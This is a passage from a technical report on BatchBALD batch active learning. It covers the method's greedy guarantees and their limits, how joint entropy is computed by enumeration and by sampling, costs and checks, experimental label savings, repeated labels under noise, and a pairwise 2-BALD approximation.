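Their paper also covers observations with different costs, which would suit a labelling project where some scans take an expert longer than others. Trying every possible starting triple and then choosing by gain per unit of cost keeps the full guarantee but takes on the order of N⁵ entropy calculations. A simpler version takes on the order of N² and guarantees half as much.

Krause and Guestrin could not always compute the entropies exactly, so they also bounded the number of samples needed. Their method draws values for the readings already chosen, computes the exact entropy of a new reading given each draw, and averages the results. In this report's notation, keeping every gain within ε nats of its true value, with probability at least 1 − δ, takes about

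½ (ln c / ε)² ln(2bN / δ)

draws per gain, and errors of that size reduce the greedy guarantee by at most 2bε nats. For a batch of ten from 60,000 points with ten classes, an error of 0.01 nats and 95% confidence, this comes to about 450,000 draws, and the guarantee loses at most 0.2 nats. For a fixed total loss the number grows roughly with b², compared with c^b for full enumeration. The bound is very pessimistic: in their temperature experiment, extra samples brought no significant improvement in the sets of five sensors that the algorithm chose.

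The bound assumes that the probabilities for a new reading given the earlier ones are known exactly, so it doesn't account for the error in BatchBALD from having too few posterior samples.

### Where the guarantee stops

With a fixed set of posterior samples and full enumeration, the estimated score is the mutual information between the labels and the index of the posterior sample. The labels are independent given that index, so the proof still works, and the greedy batch gets at least 63% of the best *estimated* score. However, once a batch reaches the ln k ceiling, its estimated score cannot increase, so the guarantee holds whatever points the algorithm adds afterwards and can't show whether they are useful. A poor posterior also makes the guarantee less useful, since the batch may be very informative about a distribution that does not describe the model's actual uncertainty.

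Random error weakens the guarantee through the 2bε term. If each gain could be wrong by 0.02 nats, a batch of 40 could lose 1.6 nats, a large part of the 4.61 that 100 posterior samples can represent. In *Advancing Deep Active Learning & Data Subset Selection*, Kirsch (2024) scored 1,000 MNIST images as candidates for tenth place in a batch, using several different sets of 100 posterior samples. The scores changed more from one set to another than they differed between images within a set, so without the shared dropout masks the choice would be essentially random. *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* adds that estimates from sampled label configurations do not work well in practice, and gives seven points as a common limit on batch size.

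Even an exact BatchBALD score measures information about the network's weights, which is only loosely related to test accuracy, since some weights may matter mainly for inputs that seldom occur. Kirsch and colleagues warn that BatchBALD does poorly on unbalanced test sets because it selects points to learn about all classes, regardless of how common they are. The score in Krause and Guestrin's sensor experiments was more closely related to accuracy because it measured information about the regional temperatures they wanted to predict. Five sensors chosen this way gave more accurate predictions than 20 chosen greedily for joint entropy.

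Kirsch discusses an alternative, expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which measures information about the predictions of interest instead. The guarantee may not hold for this target, because candidate labels are independent given all the parameters but generally not given the label of another input. The coin-flip problem with X, Y and Z can therefore occur again.

### Labelling one point at a time

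Greedy selection builds the batch one point at a time but chooses all b points before any label arrives. Waiting for each label before choosing the next point can provide much more information from the same number of labels. Suppose a classifier has one parameter, a threshold that is equally likely to lie in any of eight adjacent intervals. The pool has a point at each of the seven boundaries between them, and a noiseless label shows which side of the threshold a point is on. Labelling the middle point of the remaining range each time identifies the right interval with three labels, which provide 3 ln 2 = 2.079 nats. Three points fixed in advance divide the range into only four pieces, so their labels can provide at most ln 4 = 1.386 nats.

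Here, greedy BatchBALD chooses the middle point and the two quarter points. No batch of the same size is better, but one of the quarter points always turns out to be useless. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) distinguish choosing a fixed subset from following a conditional plan, in which each choice depends on earlier outcomes. The best plan is at least as good on average as the best subset, because a plan can ignore the outcomes.

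The advantage also holds at each step. Given the same earlier points, choosing the next one after seeing their labels is at least as good on average, because the choice can depend on those labels. In the threshold example, a quarter point has an expected gain of 0.347 nats while the middle label is unknown. Once that label is known, the quarter point in the half containing the threshold has a gain of 0.693 nats.

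Kirsch and colleagues also treat single acquisitions as the ideal, but one step of their argument is wrong in general. They assume that "training our model captures all available information" and state that a candidate's gain with the earlier labels unknown is never lower than its BALD score with those labels known. The quarter point is a counterexample. Its score rises from 0.347 to 0.693 if the threshold is in its half and falls to zero if the threshold is in the other half, so only the average stays at 0.347. Kirsch's thesis restates the algorithm and the 63% guarantee without this argument.

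The ideal depends on retraining that updates the posterior exactly as Bayes' rule would. The BatchBALD experiments trained a freshly initialised network each round, and its dropout samples only approximate the new posterior. The average over possible labels uses the model's own predictions, so it is right only if those predictions are well calibrated. Kirsch and colleagues extend the 1 − 1/e guarantee to the whole active learning loop under these idealised conditions. However, the theorem for fixed sets does not cover choices that depend on earlier labels. *Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that choosing each test greedily is near-optimal when the noise satisfies a separability condition, and gives examples where the greedy policy fails to select informative tests when the condition does not hold.

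Chen and Krause (2013), in *Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization*, proved a guarantee that accounts for observed outcomes. Under adaptive submodularity, greedy batches compete with the best batch policy, and in some cases even with fully sequential labelling. Adaptive submodularity requires that an item's expected gain never rises as outcomes are observed, whatever they are. Mutual information can violate this. In the threshold example, a quarter point is worth 0.562 nats before any labels arrive and 0.693 once the middle point's label shows that the threshold is in the same half.

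## Computing the joint entropy by enumeration and by sampling

Each greedy step scores every candidate left in the pool with BatchBALD, and nearly all the computation goes into the joint entropy of the labels. Kirsch and colleagues calculate this entropy exactly for small batches by enumerating every label configuration. When there are too many configurations to enumerate, they estimate it from sampled ones.

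### The exact calculation

Suppose the algorithm is choosing the nth point, so the batch already has n − 1. The calculation uses two tables of probabilities. The first, P, has a row for each label configuration of the chosen points and a column for each posterior sample, which makes it c^(n−1) by k. An entry is the probability of that configuration under that sample. The second, Q, is c by k and holds the probability of each of the candidate's labels under each sample. The score then takes four steps:

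1. Pair each row of P with each row of Q, multiply the two rows entry by entry, and average the k products. This gives the probability of each of the c^n extended configurations.
2. Multiply each of these probabilities p by ln(1/p) and add up the results to get the joint entropy.
3. Add up the noise terms of all n points, meaning their average entropies under single posterior samples.
4. Subtract the noise total from the joint entropy.

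Multiplying the rows in step 1 is valid because labels are independent once the parameters are fixed. The whole step is a single matrix product, (1/k)PQᵀ, which graphics processors compute very quickly.

In the running example, A is the first point in the batch, so P has two rows:

| | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sample 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has label 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A has label 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

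For candidate B, the row of Q for label 1 is 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2. The probability that A and B both have label 1 is therefore (0.72 + 0.18 + 0.08 + 0.02)/4 = 0.25, and each of the other three configurations also has probability 0.25. For candidate A', the same calculation gives 0.41 for each configuration where the labels agree and 0.09 for each where they differ.

| Batch | Joint entropy | Sum of noise terms | Score | Gain over A alone |
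|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A' | 1.165 | 0.650 | 0.514 | 0.146 |
| A, B | 1.386 | 0.825 | 0.561 | 0.193 |

The scores come from unrounded entropies. B's label is 0.175 nats noisier than that of A', but B raises the joint entropy by 0.222 nats more than A' does, so the algorithm picks B.

### Reusing work between steps

After adding B to the batch, the algorithm extends P by multiplying each of its rows by each row of B's table, entry by entry. The new P has four rows, and the row for both labels being 1 is 0.72, 0.18, 0.08, 0.02. If the batch had room for a third point, the algorithm would multiply P by the table for A' in the same way and get a score of 0.707 nats. The gain from A' would still be 0.146, because B shares no information with A or its copy.

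The columns of P must stay separate until the final average. Averaging them after each pick would make the table k times smaller, but it would lose the information about which posterior samples gave high probability to which labels, and the correlations between points depend on that information.

All candidates in a step use the same P. The candidates' own tables do not change between steps, so the network processes the pool only once per batch. With 60,000 images and 100 posterior samples, that is 6 million passes through the network, compared with about 60 million if each of ten steps repeated them. The algorithm also calculates the noise terms only once. *Greedy algorithm and score computation*, a documentation page for Kirsch's implementation, shows the code for this loop, which also sets the score of each chosen point to minus infinity. Otherwise the algorithm could pick the same image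 twice, because under the model, a second label is a new noisy draw that still adds some information.

The same page includes a small test with four points, four classes and 20 posterior samples. Each point has a BALD score of 0.0307 nats. The joint score rises to 0.0596 with two points, 0.0869 with three and 0.1128 with four, so the gain from each added point shrinks slowly, from 0.0307 to 0.0258. The joint score is a small difference between two much larger numbers. For all four points, the joint entropy of the labels is about 4.94 nats and the noise terms add up to 4.83, so a 1% error in the joint entropy alone would change the score by more than 40%.

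### Why the dropout masks must stay fixed

The matrix product is valid only if column j corresponds to the same parameters in every table. With dropout, this requires using the same k masks for the whole pool.

Suppose the network drew new masks before processing A', and these gave the same four predictions in a different order: 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1. The BALD score of A' would not change. But all four joint probabilities with A would become 0.25, and the joint score would rise from 0.514 to 0.736 nats, the sum of the two BALD scores. This is more than the 0.561 for A and B, so the algorithm would choose the copy. With many independently drawn masks, correlations between points average out and BatchBALD reduces to top-b selection, while requiring much more computation.

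Standard dropout layers draw new masks on every call, so the network needs modified layers. *Custom consistent dropout modules*, from the same documentation, describes one such layer, which draws k masks when evaluation starts, makes k copies of each input, and applies mask j to copy j of every input. During training, it draws a new mask for each example.

*Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* warns that fixing the masks only within each group of images that the network processes together loses the correlations between groups. Doing so also makes the scores incomparable across groups, since each group would have its own posterior samples. The sample code in those notes, however, draws separate masks for each input in a group, so anyone who copies it will lose the correlations within groups too.

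Fixed masks also reduce the variance of the scores. Kirsch and colleagues therefore recommend them for BALD too in their poster, although they report in their paper that BALD usually did better with the extra noise. Ensembles don't need fixed masks because each member is already a fixed setting of the parameters. The Bayesian logistic regression that Hu and Mussmann use doesn't need them either, because it stores 400 sampled settings of the weights.

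### Sampling the configurations

For larger batches, P has too many rows to list. The sampled version draws m of them at random according to their probability. It samples labels only for the chosen points and still sums over all c labels of the candidate.

To draw a configuration, the algorithm takes a posterior sample and draws a label for each chosen point from that sample's predictions. *Computing joint entropies exactly or by using importance sampling* documents this part of Kirsch's code, which draws m/k configurations from each posterior sample, or 100 from each when m = 10,000 and k = 100. The code then calculates the probability of every configuration under all k samples. The BatchBALD paper's appendix assumes draws from the averaged distribution of the chosen points' labels, and the code samples from that distribution, although Hu and Mussmann write that the paper leaves the sampling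 distribution unspecified.

Write ŷ for a drawn configuration and y for the candidate's label. Averaging over the posterior samples gives

p(ŷ) = (1/k) Σⱼ p(ŷ | ωⱼ) and p(ŷ, y) = (1/k) Σⱼ p(ŷ | ωⱼ) p(y | ωⱼ),

and the estimate of the joint entropy is

H ≈ (1/m) Σ_ŷ Σ_y [p(ŷ, y) / p(ŷ)] ln(1/p(ŷ, y)),

where the outer sum runs over the m draws and the inner sum over the c labels. Dividing by p(ŷ) is the importance-sampling correction. The draws come from the average over all posterior samples, so the estimate reweights sample j by p(ŷ | ωⱼ)/p(ŷ), which is how much better or worse it predicts ŷ than the average does.

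If the draw gives A label 1, for instance, the four weights are 1.8, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.2. Divided by four, these are the updated probabilities that Bayes' rule gave earlier for the same label. The ratio p(ŷ, y)/p(ŷ) is therefore the candidate's predicted probability of y after an imagined update on ŷ, and the estimate simplifies to

H ≈ (1/m) Σ_ŷ [ln(1/p(ŷ)) + H(y | ŷ)].

The first part is the surprise of the drawn configuration, and the second is the entropy of the candidate's label after the imagined update. For candidate A', drawing label 1 for A gives 0.693 + 0.471 = 1.165 nats, after rounding. For candidate B, the same draw gives 0.693 + 0.693 = 1.386 nats. Drawing label 0 gives the same totals, so a single draw is enough in this symmetrical example.

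The surprise generally varies a lot from draw to draw, and this variation caused the standard error of 0.02 nats in the earlier example with ten independent labels. However, the surprise doesn't depend on the candidate. If all candidates share the same draws, their estimates contain the same surprise term, and its error doesn't affect the ranking. Only errors in the average of H(y | ŷ) can change the ranking. If the difference in H(y | ŷ) between two candidates has a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across configurations, 10,000 shared draws estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.003 nats.

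Using the same sampled configurations for every candidate therefore matters as much as using many of them. If we also sampled the candidate's label and used a separate set of configurations for each candidate, the noise in the surprise would again affect every comparison.

### When to switch

Kirsch and colleagues use whichever method is faster. With ten classes, they switch to 10,000 draws after roughly four points because a fifth would make the exact table ten times larger than the sampled one. The code compares c^(n−1), the number of rows in the exact table, with m, so it still uses the exact table for four chosen points to select the fifth and starts sampling with the sixth.

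The switch to sampling comes much earlier with more classes. With the 47 classes of EMNIST, two points have 2,209 configurations and three have 103,823, so the last exact table covers two points. Choosing the fifth point of an EMNIST batch from an exact table would require 4.9 million configurations of the first four, about 490 times the 10,000 draws. With two classes, exact tables remain smaller than the sampled one up to 13 chosen points.

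*Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* (2021) uses nearly the same scheme to compute a different score, which is based on pairs of posterior samples that disagree about many labels. It enumerates configurations for batches of fewer than four points and uses importance sampling with 10,000 draws for larger batches.

After the switch, Kirsch's code draws a new set of configurations each time a point joins the batch, so it has to recalculate P from the stored predictions. For nine chosen points, this takes about 9 million multiplications. Scoring the whole pool takes tens of thousands of times more.

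### Time and memory

Scoring one candidate takes c × m × k multiplications, one for each combination of a candidate's label, a drawn configuration and a posterior sample. For the whole pool this is

c × m × N × k = 10 × 10,000 × 60,000 × 100 = 6 × 10^11

multiplications per greedy step, plus 6 × 10^9 logarithms. The early steps are cheaper. Choosing the first point takes 6 × 10^7 multiplications, and the cost grows tenfold with each point until the fifth, when it levels off. A batch of ten takes about 3.7 × 10^12 in total, almost all of it from the fifth point onwards.

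Kirsch and colleagues give the general cost as O(b c min(c^b, m) N k), compared with O(c^b N^b k) for finding the best batch exhaustively. For a batch of ten, the exhaustive formula gives 6 × 10^59. This figure counts each ordering of the same batch separately, but without the repeats it is still more than 10^53.

*Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) gives matching formulas but attributes the whole reduction to sampling the label configurations. Sampling replaces only the factor c^b, with c × m. Greedy selection replaces N^b with b × N, and would do so even with exact entropies. With both, computing time grows linearly with batch size once sampling has started. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) still considers BatchBALD practical only up to tens of points because of its computing time. The limit of seven points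 in *Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* is about accuracy, so a faster computer would not remove it.

Memory rules out exact enumeration before ten points. The main table has c^(n−1) × k entries, which take four bytes each in the usual single precision:

| Ten classes, 100 posterior samples | Exact | Sampled, m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Table P when choosing the 5th point | 4 MB | 4 MB |
| Table P when choosing the 10th point | 400 GB | 4 MB |
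| Joint probabilities for one candidate as 10th point | 40 GB | 0.4 MB |

Choosing an eleventh point exactly would require storing the table for the first ten, which would take 4 TB. The sampled version also needs a lot of memory when the pool is large. The joint probabilities for all 60,000 candidates would take 24 GB, so the code scores the candidates in groups, starting with 1,024 at a time. The code's documentation gives a limit of about five variables for exact calculation, depending on available memory and the number of classes.

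Hu and Mussmann left BatchBALD out of their experiments with batches of 20 because it was too slow and could run out of memory. They describe the method as enumerating all configurations. With two classes, as in most of their datasets, 19 chosen points have 524,288 configurations. If their runs did enumerate these, sampling 10,000 configurations instead would have reduced the work for the last point by a factor of about 52.

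### Choosing m and k

The number of draws, m, has no effect until sampling starts. After that it controls the random error in the average of H(y | ŷ). Hu and Mussmann prove a bound for their own method that also fits BatchBALD's sampled step, since the proof only needs each draw to contribute a value between 0 and ln c. With probability 1 − δ, the chosen point's gain is below the best available by at most

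2 ln c × √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

With 60,000 candidates, ten classes, 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, this worst-case bound is 0.12 nats. The error will usually be far smaller, but a guarantee of 0.12 nats is too loose to rank the leading candidates when they differ by 0.005.

The number of posterior samples, k, matters from the first point onward because even the "exact" entropies have the bias and the ln k ceiling described earlier.

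Once sampling has started, scoring time depends on the product m × k, so draws can be traded for posterior samples without increasing it. Going from m = 10,000 and k = 100 to 1,000 of each raises the ceiling from 4.61 to 6.91 nats, but it makes the random error from the draws about three times larger and increases the number of passes through the network for the pool from 6 million to 60 million. This is probably worthwhile for a large batch whose score is already close to the ceiling, but for a small batch it may only add noise.

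A value of k that works well for prediction may be too small for joint entropies. Hu and Mussmann chose k = 400 after preliminary experiments that selected points for labelling at random. Such experiments can show whether 400 samples predict well, but they don't test joint scores. Kirsch and colleagues report 99% accuracy with ten posterior samples for a network trained on all of MNIST. They also used ten samples to choose batches of ten from a version of MNIST with added near-copies, which limited the estimated mutual information to 2.30 nats for the whole batch.

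### Checking the estimates

The documentation checks sampling against enumeration on a batch small enough for both, with four variables of four classes each. The exact joint entropy is 4.6479 nats, and two separate sets of 100,000 draws gave estimates of 4.6472 and 4.6458. A harder test used all eight variables with m set to 256, which rounds down to 12 draws for each of the 20 posterior samples, or 240 in total. The estimate was 9.1794 nats against a reference value of 9.2756. An error of about 0.1 is expected with so few draws, but it is nearly as large as the entire four-point score in the earlier test.

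This check can expose a programming mistake or a value of m that is far too small, but both versions use the same posterior samples, so it cannot show whether k is large enough. Repeating the selection can separate the two sources of error:

- To test m, keep the posterior samples and draw new label configurations. If the chosen points change, the draws are affecting the result.
- To test k, draw new dropout masks from the same trained network and repeat the whole selection. If the points change much more than in the first test, extra label configurations are unlikely to help.

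A different selection can be equally good, since a batch loses nothing when one near-duplicate replaces another. Comparing the two batches' scores on a third, much larger set of posterior samples is more informative. This takes little compute because it involves two batches instead of 60,000 candidates. Scoring one batch of ten with m = 10,000 and k = 10,000 takes about 2 × 10^9 multiplications, roughly a three-hundredth of an ordinary greedy step, and the ceiling rises to 9.21 nats. Fresh posterior samples also make the comparison fairer, because each batch was selected partly due to errors that raised its score on the original samples.

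The tables from the selection contain two more warning signs. The first is a drop in the recorded total from one step to the next. An exact score never falls when a point joins the batch, so a drop means that noise from the label draws is larger than the gain. The second is a low effective number of posterior samples. This number is 1/Σwⱼ², where w₁ to w_k are the weights on the samples after an imagined update, scaled to add up to 1. In the running example it falls from 4 to 2.4 after a label for A and to 1.8 after labels for A and B. When it is close to 1 for most of the drawn configurations, nearly all the weight in each of those is on one posterior sample. The score is then almost at its maximum, and the rest of the batch is chosen almost at random. Using more posterior samples or a smaller batch fixes this.

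With dropout, an extra sample takes fairly little compute because it only needs another pass over the pool. With an ensemble, each extra sample requires training another network, so the closest substitute is to leave out one or two members at a time and see whether the selection changes.

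## What BatchBALD saved in experiments and where it picks badly

In 2019, Kirsch and colleagues tested the greedy algorithm on four image datasets. They report the median of six trials. The table shows how many labels each method needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Experiment | b | k | Ceiling ln k (nats) | Accuracy | BatchBALD | BALD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated MNIST, two extra copies | 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 90% | 100 | 280 |
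| MNIST | 10 | 100 | 4.61 | 90% | 90 | 120 |
| MNIST | 10 | 100 | 4.61 | 95% | 200 | 250 |
| CINIC-10 | 10 | 50 | 3.91 | 59% | 1,170 | 1,330 |

The fourth collection, EMNIST, has no such threshold and comes further down.

The label counts exclude the validation set, which was used to decide when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. For CINIC-10, this set had 20,000 labelled images, about 17 times the number of labels BatchBALD acquired. The comparison is fair because both methods used a validation set, but someone who has to pay for every label would probably get worse results than the table suggests.

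### Pools full of near-copies

For Repeated MNIST, Kirsch and colleagues copied every training image twice and added slight random noise to the pixels, so the pool consisted of near-identical triplets. Top-b selection with BALD did worse on this pool than picking images at random. When they varied the number of extra copies, BALD needed 120 labels with none, 160 with one, 280 with two and 300 with four, while BatchBALD needed 100 every time.

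If BALD had always selected every copy, and the network had learned nothing from the copies, its label count would have risen from 120 to 240, 360 and 600. The actual increases were smaller, probably in part because BALD's dropout masks varied between candidates, which gave copies different scores and kept some out of the batch.

Other scores share BALD's flaw. In the NeurIPS reviews of the paper (2019), one reviewer expected any score to collect redundant points if the algorithm ignores the rest of the batch. Two other top-b scores, one based on the probability of the most likely class and the other on how much the class probabilities vary between posterior samples, did only about as well as random choice on Repeated MNIST. Another reviewer wanted to see the effect of scoring only a random part of the pool, which makes copies less likely to be considered for the same batch. With a tenth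 of the pool, an image would have at least one of its two copies among the candidates only 19% of the time.

The ceiling of 2.30 nats makes BatchBALD's result harder to interpret, because it leaves only 0.23 per point in a batch of ten. The best single images can score far more than that. In OATML's MNIST example, where the network was already 90% accurate, the top BALD scores were above 0.6. Four such images with no overlap would reach the ceiling, and BatchBALD would then choose the other six almost at random. Random picks are rarely copies of one another, so such a batch could still do much better than one full of triplets. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that near-copies ruin top-b selection, but weaker evidence that an accurate joint score fixes the problem.

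More posterior samples may not have helped much here. BatchBALD needed 100 labels with k = 10 and no extra copies, and a median of 90, one batch fewer, with k = 100 in the main MNIST experiment.

### Ordinary digits and larger batches

On MNIST without copies, BatchBALD needed 25% fewer labels than BALD to reach 90% accuracy and 20% fewer to reach 95%. The quartiles for reaching 95% were 190 and 230 labels for BatchBALD, against 250 and more than 300 for BALD, so the middle halves of the trials did not overlap. But six trials is a small sample, and all of them started from the same 20 labelled images, so the spread does not show how much the results depend on the starting images.

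Changes to the network and its training saved more labels than BatchBALD did. Gal and colleagues needed 335 labels to reach 95% accuracy with BALD, while the 2019 rerun needed 250. Kirsch and colleagues attribute this 85-label difference to the architecture, the training settings and the way they retrained the model. Switching from BALD to BatchBALD saved another 50 labels.

BatchBALD's advantage over BALD grew with batch size. BALD's accuracy for a given number of labels fell substantially as batches grew from one point to 40. BatchBALD did equally well with batches of five and ten, and only slightly worse with 40. With batches of ten, it came close to BALD acquiring one point at a time. This comparison matters most in practice, because acquiring 200 labels takes 20 rounds of training in batches of ten and 200 rounds one at a time.

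Choosing the batch takes up some of the time saved on training. Kirsch and colleagues found that BatchBALD took only slightly longer in total than BALD with the same batch size, but later timings are less favourable. *Speeding Up BatchBALD* (2023) reports that, on the same MNIST setup, choosing a batch of five took one minute and a batch of ten took 30 minutes. Kirsch measured about nine minutes for ten points and 89 minutes for 100, using 20 posterior samples and a pool of 10,000 points. A half-hour wait matters much more when the network is small and retrains quickly than when each round involves a medical specialist.

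### Letters and photographs

EMNIST was a harder test because it has 47 classes. Kirsch and colleagues acquired images in batches of five and used ten posterior samples. They started with no labelled images, so they chose the first batch using an untrained network. BatchBALD did better than both BALD and random choice, while BALD did no better than random choice.

The chosen images help explain this. BALD picked very few examples of some classes, while BatchBALD spread its picks more evenly than even random choice did, without knowing any image's class in advance. This is a little surprising, because ten posterior samples limit the joint score to 2.30 nats for the entire batch, while one fully informative EMNIST label would provide ln 47 = 3.85. The joint score seems useful for spreading out a small batch even when its value in nats is badly wrong.

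The published paper added an experiment on CINIC-10, which mixes images from the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, after two NeurIPS reviewers asked for a harder test than MNIST and its variants. Kirsch and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and acquired labels only to fine-tune it. BatchBALD outperformed BALD after about 500 labels and reached 59% accuracy with 160 fewer labels than BALD, a saving of 12%. This was the smallest relative saving in the table, in the most realistic of the four experiments.

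One reviewer also asked for comparisons with other batch methods, such as CoreSet. The published experiments compare BatchBALD only with random choice and top-b selection, so they show that it improves on methods that ignore redundancy, but not that it is the best way to account for redundancy.

### The limits that Kirsch and colleagues state

The paper names three weaknesses. The first is that when the test set is unbalanced, BatchBALD uses labels on rare classes that hardly affect accuracy. Kirsch and colleagues expect it to do well when the pool is unbalanced but the test set is balanced, though they did not test this, and a NeurIPS reviewer could not see why a balanced test set should matter. The points BatchBALD selected on EMNIST were spread evenly across classes, which gives this expectation some indirect support.

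BatchBALD also treats unlabelled images only as candidates and learns nothing from them, so it can score an odd image that resembles no other above one that represents thousands. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues similarly criticise BALD for ignoring how inputs are distributed, and so tending to favour data with little relevance to prediction. In the BatchBALD paper, Kirsch and colleagues suggest that semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled data together, could improve the model's uncertainty estimates, but they leave this for future work.

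The third weakness is noise in the estimate, part of which comes from dropout's rough approximation to the posterior. *Scalable Batch-Mode Deep Bayesian Active Learning via Equivalence Class Annealing* warns that BALD can fail when the posterior samples cluster around poor hypotheses. Drawing more samples from the same bad approximation would not fix this.

### Choosing the same location twice

A later objection is to the score itself, and would apply even if the estimate were exact. In *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, Ober, Power and colleagues give an example where BatchBALD picks the same location twice. The problem has two classes, and the model is a Gaussian process, which treats the values of an unknown function at any set of inputs as jointly normal. The algorithm can request two labels anywhere along a line, and the BatchBALD score is highest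 when both are at x = 1.

Ober and colleagues attribute this to a confusion of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They think the noisier labels near x = 1 add enough uncertainty to weaken the effect of scoring the batch jointly. Their own criterion, which uses the predicted probabilities instead of the labels, selects x = 0 and x = 1.

In an exact calculation, however, noise can't raise the score this way, because BatchBALD subtracts it. This is why *ConBatch-BAL* (2025) calls the BatchBALD score a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

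Noise does change how quickly repeated labels lose their value. The table shows the gain from labelling point A from the running example once and then again, at different noise levels.

| P(label 1) under samples 1 to 4 | First label | Second label | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.146 | 40% |
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.082 | 0.069 | 84% |

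A second label at the same location adds nothing if labels are noiseless, but it is worth almost as much as the first if they are very noisy, because the first then reveals little. This is why people repeat noisy measurements. Ober and colleagues observed a small penalty for repeating, which is what a correct calculation should give at a noisy location if the noise in each label is independent.

Whether BatchBALD chooses a copy then depends on the alternatives. In the running example, it chooses B over A' because B's gain is 0.193 nats and that of A' is 0.146. If B were slightly noisier, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, its gain would drop to 0.131 and BatchBALD would choose the copy, A'. That choice would be correct under the model, since A and A' together would provide 0.514 nats, compared with 0.499 for A and B.

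Repeats can be the best choice even when the aim is prediction. Binois, Huang and colleagues (2017) studied this for noisy computer simulations in *Replication or exploration?*. They also used Gaussian processes, but with numerical outputs instead of classes, and chose each new run to minimise the average squared prediction error over all inputs. In one example with five existing locations, the best sixth run repeats one of them if the noise elsewhere is high and uses a new location if that noise is low.

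### When a second label is wasted

The argument for repeats fails if asking again produces the same answer. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) calls this persistent noise and contrasts it with measurement error, where each repetition can give a different result. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) says that in many applications a test can't be repeated, or gives the same result when it is.

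Noise in human labels is often closer to the persistent kind. A radiologist who misreads an unclear scan may well misread it again, though a second radiologist might not. In Repeated MNIST the noise is entirely persistent, because a copied image keeps the original's label. The label of A therefore determines the label of A', so the correct joint score for the pair is 0.368 nats, the same as for A alone, but BatchBALD gives the pair 0.514.

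BatchBALD therefore overrates copies in the experiment that Kirsch and colleagues designed to show that it avoids them. It still avoided them well enough, probably because most digits are clear and the model predicted little noise in their labels. It could do worse on pools with more ambiguous images. The algorithm never selects the same pool entry twice, but one NeurIPS reviewer noticed that this rule doesn't stop it from selecting near-copies. Correcting the score would require modeling how similar points share label noise. Labels would then no longer be independent given the parameters, and both the fast calculation and the 63% guarantee depend on that independence.

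A repeat can also be the wrong choice when the goal is to predict labels rather than to learn about the parameters. Take the noisier version of B again, and suppose we want to know which label is likelier at A and which at B. One label for A gives the right answer there 90% of the time. A second label for A leaves this at 90%. If it matches the first, confidence in the answer rises to 99% but the answer stays the same, and if it differs, both answers are equally likely. A label for B would instead raise the chance of being right about B from 50% to 75%. BatchBALD still scores the second label for A higher, by 0.015 nats, because that label gives more information about the parameters.

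Information about the labels to be predicted is more directly related to performance. Sporring (2026) explains in *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* that an exact Bayesian update turns this information into an expected improvement in log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, but a learner that only approximates the update can lose some of the benefit. There is no such conversion for information about the parameters. The Gaussian-process example compares the two scores but doesn't measure how either pair of labels would change the model's predictions, so it doesn't show whether labelling x = 1 twice was a mistake.

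## Approximating the joint score with pairs of points

Computing one joint entropy takes nearly all of BatchBALD's running time, and that entropy only corrects the sum of the BALD scores for overlap. A faster method could keep the sum and approximate only the correction.

### The size of the correction

The correction is a known quantity, the total correlation of the labels. This is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy:

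TC(y₁, …, y_b) = Σ H(yᵢ) − H(y₁, …, y_b).

It is zero when the labels are independent and positive otherwise. Rearranging gives the joint entropy as Σ H(yᵢ) − TC. The noise terms in BatchBALD are already a sum over single points, so each H(yᵢ) pairs up with its own noise term to make a BALD score, and

BatchBALD = Σ BALD(xᵢ) − TC(y₁, …, y_b).

Top-b selection therefore overstates the value of a batch by exactly the total correlation. For A and A', this is 0.222 nats, and subtracting it from 0.736 gives the 0.514 found earlier.

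Nothing is cheaper yet, because the total correlation contains the same joint entropy. But it can be expanded by inclusion and exclusion, the rule for measuring a union of overlapping regions by adding the regions, subtracting the overlaps of pairs, adding back the overlaps of triples, and so on. For three labels, the chain rule gives

TC(y₁, y₂, y₃) = I(y₁; y₂) + I(y₁; y₃) + I(y₂; y₃ | y₁).

The last term is I(y₂; y₃) minus a three-way term, I(y₁; y₂; y₃), which is the amount by which knowing y₁ reduces the information that y₂ and y₃ share. In general,

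TC = Σ I(yᵢ; yⱼ) − Σ I(yᵢ; yⱼ; yₗ) + …,

with every pair and every triple counted once.

### Stopping at pairs

*Speeding Up BatchBALD* cuts this series short. Kirsch calls the resulting family k-BALD, where k is the size of the largest group of labels kept in the expansion and has nothing to do with the number of posterior samples. The pairwise member is

2-BALD = Σ BALD(xᵢ) − Σ I(yᵢ; yⱼ), with each pair counted once.

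Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov proposed the same idea in *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* and named it Large BatchBALD. The two papers appeared ten days apart in January 2023, though Kirsch had described the idea in a blog post in July 2022. Rubashevskii and colleagues cite both the post and the paper and state that their work was concurrent and independent.

In greedy selection, the gain from adding x to a batch G becomes

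BALD(x) − Σ I(y; yᵢ), summing over the points of G.

*Submodularity & Batch Acquisition* shows that learning the label of one point lowers the expected BALD score of another by exactly the mutual information between their labels. Each term that 2-BALD subtracts is therefore the expected drop in the candidate's score if only one of the chosen points were labelled. 2-BALD adds up these drops as if they did not overlap.

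### What the pairs cost

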